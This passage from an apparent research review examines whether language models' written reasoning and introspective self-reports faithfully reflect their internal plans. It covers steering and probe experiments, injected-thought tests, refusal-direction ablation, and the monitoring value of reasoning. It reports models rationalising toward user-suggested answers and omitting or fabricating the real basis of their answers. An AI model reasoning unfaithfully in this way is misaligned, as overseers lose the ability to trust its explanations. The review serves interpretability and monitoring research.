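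The researchers argue that when a model invents premises, its reasoning is intact but aimed at an answer already chosen. But in a random sample of 200 steered responses that they had a language model re-examine, that model had originally put only 47 in this category and had classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Strong steering seems to have damaged the reasoning at least as often as it redirected it.

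The method also failed on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. A probe could predict its answers about anachronisms with an AUC above 0.9, yet steering along the same direction hardly changed them. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models depend more on what they write. A better test would add the vector only at the last token before the reasoning and let the model generate the rest without steering. If the reasoning still led to the new answer, that would be much stronger evidence that the early state is a plan.

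### When a model needs the written steps

If a model has to write out intermediate steps to find an answer, it can only guess that answer in advance. Balesni and colleagues' two-hop questions about invented facts are a clear example. Defenders of written reasoning therefore argue that it should be most informative on hard problems, where the model has to do some of the calculation in the text.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on DeepSeek-R1 (671B parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer with a probe and also forced the model to answer immediately. Another language model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, it indicated. On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were accurate from early on, well before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, all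 three methods started near chance in both models and improved gradually.

The paper compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on, and a difference near 0 means that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which supports the argument well. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a sizeable mismatch remained even on the hard questions. The reader could also decline to name an answer until the text indicated one, which makes some gap on easy questions almost inevitable.

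In one MMLU question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90 per cent confidence from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In a question about Python, the probe initially predicted an answer based on Python 2, but its prediction changed at step 38, when the model identified the question as being about Python 3. Reversals and sudden realisations were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was not high throughout. Boppana and colleagues take these moments as signs of real uncertainty. They didn't steer the models, so their evidence shows when the answer becomes readable but not what causes it.

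To test whether written reasoning affects the answer, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted a mistake in one step of Gemma 2 9B's reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 22.3 per cent on MMLU and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. Its ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5 to 74.8 to 57.9 per cent. On easy problems, it usually reached the right answer despite the mistake.

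The comparison is not quite fair, because the mistakes in GSM8K were changes to numbers or operations and the others were misleading statements. So Jia and Mu tried both kinds on maths problems of different difficulty. Misleading statements led to wrong answers in 6.5 per cent of GSM8K cases, and numerical mistakes did in 64.5 per cent of cases on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute almost all of the variation to difficulty. That probably goes too far, because misleading statements on the same arithmetic led to wrong answers in less than a quarter of cases. Difficulty still clearly matters, because across MMLU subjects, with the same format and kinds of mistake, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5 per cent in school psychology to 53.7 per cent in the global facts category.

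Some of the wrong answers on hard problems may be unrelated to the planted mistake, since a model that was right partly by luck can easily go wrong on a second attempt. Two people checked one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases originally labelled as following the mistake and reclassified 40 per cent as ignoring it. A model that follows its text closely also may not be describing how it produced that text. Jia and Mu make this distinction and claim only that the reasoning influences the answer.

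Baker and colleagues argued in 2025, according to Young, that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't mirror the internal computation, as long as it correlates with behaviour that matters for safety. When a model really solves a hard problem in writing, a reader can at least check the steps that the answer depends on.

But a hard problem makes a model write out its actual work only if the model has no easier way to get an answer. Haiku couldn't compute the cosine directly, which should have made its written steps especially informative. However, the user had suggested the answer 4, and Haiku needed only a division to produce a step that led to it.

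## Whether a model can detect and report its own plan

If a model plans a word and its explanation leaves the plan out, there are two likely reasons. The network may hold the plan in a form that it can't use when it writes the explanation, in which case better questions won't help and researchers have to read the plan from the hidden states. Or the plan may be available, and a better question or some training could be enough to get the model to state it.

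Comparing a model's explanation with its circuit can show that the explanation omits a step, but not whether the model failed to detect the step or detected it and didn't report it. Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is consistent with both possibilities. To distinguish them, researchers have to change what the network represents and check whether its reports change too.

### Putting a word in the model's mouth

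Jack Lindsey, first author of the Haiku study, tested this with nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In one experiment, he showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but wrote the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

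Next, he repeated the conversation with the same text, but added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states of the original sentence, before the reply. He made this vector by taking the model's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Opus 4.1 now often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason for thinking of the word.

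A model could judge whether a word was its own in two ways. It could reread the sentence and work out again what it would have written, or it could use what it computed before the reply, which may include a prediction of that reply. The planted vector changed the earlier computation but not the text, and the model's answer changed, so the model seems to rely at least partly on stored hidden states. If it can use those states to judge "bread", it could in principle also use them to check whether "rabbit" was represented at the newline before it wrote the line.

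Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words. A vector for an unrelated word had less effect. Adding the "bread" vector only after the reply, while the user was asking about it, did not have a similar effect, so the vector didn't work just by making "bread" seem familiar when the model answered. The model could also still copy the sentence, so the vector hadn't replaced the text.

However, a model can copy a sentence without using its meaning. The planted vector may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, and the model may have accepted the word because it fitted that subject, not because it remembered intending to say it. The vector probably carries information about both the subject and the intention, since it comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread.

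The model never intended to say "bread", so its claim that it had was false. The experiment suggests that models consult something like a stored intention, but it doesn't measure how accurately they would report a real one. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in Opus 4.1 it peaked at a layer slightly over halfway through the model.

### Noticing a planted thought

Like Comșa and Shanahan, Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. He adds that this influence must be internal, so the model can't infer its state from what it has already written. The model must also represent that it is in that state. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it says "I am thinking about love", the push may only have made it more likely to say that word. Lindsey acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that models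 meet this last condition.

To test it indirectly, he told the models that a thought might have been injected into their hidden states and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A model has to answer yes before it names the concept, so being more likely to say the word isn't enough. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and identified the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the standard models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection, and the injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions.

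In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly influenced the wording of this denial. A 20 per cent success rate shows that a correct report is possible, but relying on such reports would usually mislead a user.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a more limited result from the same kind of test in large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to name common, concrete things instead. A model like this might detect a planted rhyme word without being able to identify it.

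Applying these results to plans raises another problem. An injected thought about the ocean is noticeable because it has nothing to do with the conversation. A planned rhyme fits its context, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would probably not respond to it.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), found a mechanism that Gemma 3 27B uses to detect injected concept vectors. Features in the layers after the injection respond to many different vectors and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no when asked whether it detects an injection. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which helps explain why a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

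The researchers also found that models can detect injections better than they normally do. When they removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that produces refusals, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The share of injections that Gemma both detected and correctly named rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. In another test, adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts that were not in the vector's training data, without increasing false alarms. Gemma therefore seems to leave some injections unreported because it has learned to avoid claiming internal states, not because it lacks the information.

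The ability seems to come from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. The base model and the version trained to imitate good answers could not tell injections from controls, and the ability first appeared after preference training. The subject of the answer pairs mattered little, so the training did not need to include examples of introspection.

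### What smaller open models report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no sign that eight open models with 0.5B to 15B parameters could detect changes to their own computation. He altered hidden states, attention heads or features while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked whether their computation had changed. He also asked this in sham runs, where he had changed nothing. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models' reports distinguished real changes from sham runs with an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A statistical test indicated that any advantage over chance was smaller than 0.15 percentage points.

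However, the hidden states did contain the information, since a linear probe on them could detect the change with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in another. A model fine-tuned to report such changes also correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, although the alterations used directions absent from its training data.

Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the model's report of it. The probes alone can't establish this, but the fine-tuned model shows that a network can learn to report changes to its computation, and one model without that fine-tuning showed a trace of the ability. That model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, but it expressed less confidence when its computation had been altered. Its confidence separated real changes from sham ones with an AUC of 0.647.

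This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one for Gemma, which is larger than any of Ferrara's models and received a different kind of intervention. It shows that the two explanations for a missing report can overlap, because a model may have no working mechanism for reporting a state before training, even though a fairly small amount of training can create one. Success after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the original model could have reported the state with a better prompt.

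### What makes a representation reportable

A model may be able to report only some of what it represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from July 2026, tested this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers estimated how a small change in the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones:

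$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Because the effect is averaged over many contexts, the list shows words the model is generally disposed to write.

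In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position, the model named rugby as its sport. In a larger test with fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

That result is not very surprising, since the researchers had chosen these directions for their effect on what the model says. So they also made concept vectors in another way and split each into two parts. The first was a combination of 16 lens directions, which contained only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the second was the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size. Swapping the first part put the new item in the top five 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for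 the second. The 5 per cent fell to zero when they stopped the second part from influencing the lens directions in later layers.

Most of what the network represents about a concept therefore seems to be unavailable for this kind of report, but the network can move information into a reportable form when a task requires it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how wide a line was, numbers appeared. Changing the directions for those numbers changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines. The network seems to have represented the width as a number only when asked, although it had already used the width to break the lines.

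Each explanation of a missing report may therefore be right for some kinds of information. A model can probably report the unwritten step in a two-hop question. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" with "ant" in the lens changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. A rough estimate such as "about 92", which is part of Haiku's method for addition, may be harder to report because no obvious word stands for it, though this is a guess.

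Planned rhymes also appear in the lens. After the first line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed to suit it, which is an example of backward planning. Both endings rhyme with "night", so the intervention must have changed more than the target rhyme sound.

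This example is promising, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 could have reported its plan. The lens picks out directions that make later words more likely, and a planned rhyme has to do that to count as a plan, so it was almost certain to appear in the lens. The model could probably also name the word if asked, because the same kind of direction controlled its reports in the sports test. But in the couplet example, the researchers changed only what the model wrote and didn't ask which rhyme it had planned. They also made the exchange at every position, so the example doesn't show where the model held the plan.

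### Training models to explain themselves

If models fail to report their plans because nobody trained them to, training should help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to describe what activates features in the original model. They inserted a feature's vector into a copy's input and trained the copy to write a description such as "city names". Another language model scored how well the descriptions of new features matched existing labels.

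The trained copy scored 76 out of 100, compared with 40 for an untrained copy and 59 for a method that reused the description of the most similar feature in the training data. A trained Qwen3 8B scored 70. The copy's lead over Qwen was much larger for whole hidden states, where the copy scored 50 and Qwen 21 on a separate measure of how well the descriptions predicted the model's internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, scored 34.

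Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can explain its own internals better than another model can. But the older Llama 3 8B did about as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internal representations rather than from being the same model. The copy also received the vector as an input, whereas a model reporting a rhyme plan in conversation would have to find the relevant state on its own.

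Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to explain the effect of cues in the prompt. In one task, they gave Qwen3 8B a multiple-choice question with a suggested answer and asked how its answer would change without the suggestion. The training explanations described the original model's behaviour, and an extra term in the training objective kept the model close to that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed slightly, so some of the explanations no longer applied to it.

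A model that had only memorised those explanations should have kept describing its old behaviour. But when the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figures were 82 per cent for judgements about people's conduct and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the extra term, the explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

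The researchers also patched hidden states from one question into another and measured how this affected both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so the answer and the explanation seem to depend on many of the same states. Some correlation is expected because both prompts contain the same question. But the correlation was only 0.53 in the model trained without the extra term, so training with the term seems to have linked the two processes more closely.

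This suggests that training can teach models to acknowledge the hints they often fail to mention. It is less relevant to reporting a planned rhyme, because a model can work out what it would do without a hint by considering the question again, and doesn't need to remember how it reached its first answer.

### Accurate reports and grounded ones

A model could also give an accurate report for the wrong reason, for example by repeating descriptions of rhyme planning from its training data. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore distinguishes accuracy from grounding. A report is grounded if the process it describes helps cause the report.

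They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One was Gregor Samsa, who chooses between washing machines according to features such as noise and price. Each character had hidden weights $p_i$ for five attributes, and the correct choice was the object with the higher value of

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the object's value on attribute $i$, and the fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1. The training data contained only choices, and the weights were random, so the model couldn't infer them from common sense. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, then compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices.

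The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but under the same training they never learned to report their choices accurately.

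The difference may depend on where the network stores information about its preferences. By the later stage, this information had moved five or six layers earlier. Qwen3 14B had failed to report its preferences after ordinary training, but its reports improved markedly when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The researchers suggest that the network can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough for the parts that put things into words to use it. Models may fail two-hop questions for a similar reason, when the first step finishes too late.

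To look for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each trained component contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. The two sets of estimates had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 accurate models and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

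This is a useful way to check a report without understanding it. But in the comparison, the accurate models all had more overlap than the inaccurate ones. A stricter test would include models that give accurate reports for the wrong reason, such as models trained separately to recite the right weights. Low scores for those models would be much better evidence that the measure detects grounding and not just accuracy.

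### Reading the plan from outside

Researchers can also use tools other than self-reports to translate hidden states into words. At least two such tools have recovered planned rhymes: the Jacobian lens in Sonnet 4.5, and the written descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated for Opus 4.6. In both cases, the researchers then intervened in a way that could change the rhyme.

Barez and colleagues discuss other tools of this kind. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model explain it, much as Biran and colleagues did with the bridge in two-hop questions. LatentQA fine-tunes a model to describe hidden states in words. Researchers could apply either tool to the hidden state at the newline in a couplet.

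These patching methods can use a model to interpret its own hidden states, but the result isn't a self-report because the researcher chooses the state and supplies it as input. In a self-report, the model itself has to find the state. Lindsey describes such methods as tricking a model into analysing its states without being aware that it is doing so.

The outside tools are currently more trustworthy than self-reports for finding out whether a model has planned a particular word. They don't depend on the model's account of itself, and they can examine its hidden state before it writes the line. However, generated descriptions can contain invented details, and the basic version of the lens covers only single tokens. Self-reports would be far more convenient, because any user could ask for one without access to the hidden states. For now, the best use of the outside tools may be to check self-reports.

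### A test for planned rhymes

Researchers could test whether a model can report a planned rhyme by changing the plan and checking whether the report changes too. This requires a model in which steering at the newline changes the rhyme. After a first line that ends in "night", they could steer the newline towards "light" in some trials and "fight" in others. Both words rhyme with "night", so the sound alone couldn't explain a difference in the model's reports.

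Each trial would then continue in two separate copies of the conversation. In one, the model writes the second line, and in the other, the user asks which word that line will end with before the model has written any of it. If the model did both in the same conversation, it could name any word and then write a line to match.

For a target word $w$, the effect of steering on the line and on the report would be

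$$\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{line}} &= P(\text{line ends in } w \mid \text{steered}) - P(\text{line ends in } w \mid \text{unsteered}) \\
E_{\text{report}} &= P(\text{report names } w \mid \text{steered}) - P(\text{report names } w \mid \text{unsteered})
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose steering raises the share of lines ending in "light" from 10 to 60 per cent, so $E_{\text{line}}$ is 0.5. If the share of reports naming "light" also rises, from 10 to 55 per cent, the reports depend on the steered state. If that share stays at 10 per cent, the plan affects the line's last word but not the word the model reports.

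Comparison with unsteered trials is essential because a model could often name the right word by guessing how its line would probably end, and another model that had read only the first line might guess equally well.

Even a large effect on the reports would not by itself show that the model had detected a plan, because a model with no plan can still choose a rhyme when asked for one, and the steered newline could influence that choice. Researchers could address this by adapting Lindsey's "bread" experiment. They would write a second line ending in "light", present it as the model's own, and ask whether the model had meant to end the line that way. If the model consults its earlier plan, it should answer yes more often after steering towards "light" than after steering towards "fight".

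Researchers should also add the same vectors at a position where steering doesn't change the rhyme. If the model were then just as likely to claim the ending as its own, its answer would probably depend on the subject the vector suggests, not on the plan. This control would address the main doubt about the original "bread" experiment. Models that seem to improvise their rhymes would provide another check, because they should say that they had not yet chosen a word.

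If the line followed the steering but the report didn't, researchers could train the model to report its plans for some rhymes and test it on others. Success on the new rhymes would suggest that the model had failed to report its plan mainly because it hadn't been trained to. Repeated failure would make it more likely that the plan is in a form the model can't report, although the training could also have been inadequate.

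Nobody seems to have published this test, though a lesser-known attempt may exist. The exchange of "Soccer" for "Rugby" in *Verbalizable Representations* comes closest, because the model's report changed to match the intervention. But the model only had to name the sport and did not use the choice to write anything else. In the "fight" and "light" example, the intervention changed the plan and the words leading up to it, but the model was not asked about the plan.

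Gemma 3 27B would be a good model to start with. Ma and Rui could change its rhymes by steering at the newline, and it was better at noticing injected thoughts than the other open models of similar size that Macar and colleagues tested. Anyone can download it, so other researchers could repeat the experiment. Gemma detected many more injections after Macar and colleagues removed its refusal direction, so a failure to report the rhyme would be weak evidence that it can't detect its plan until someone repeats the test with that direction removed.
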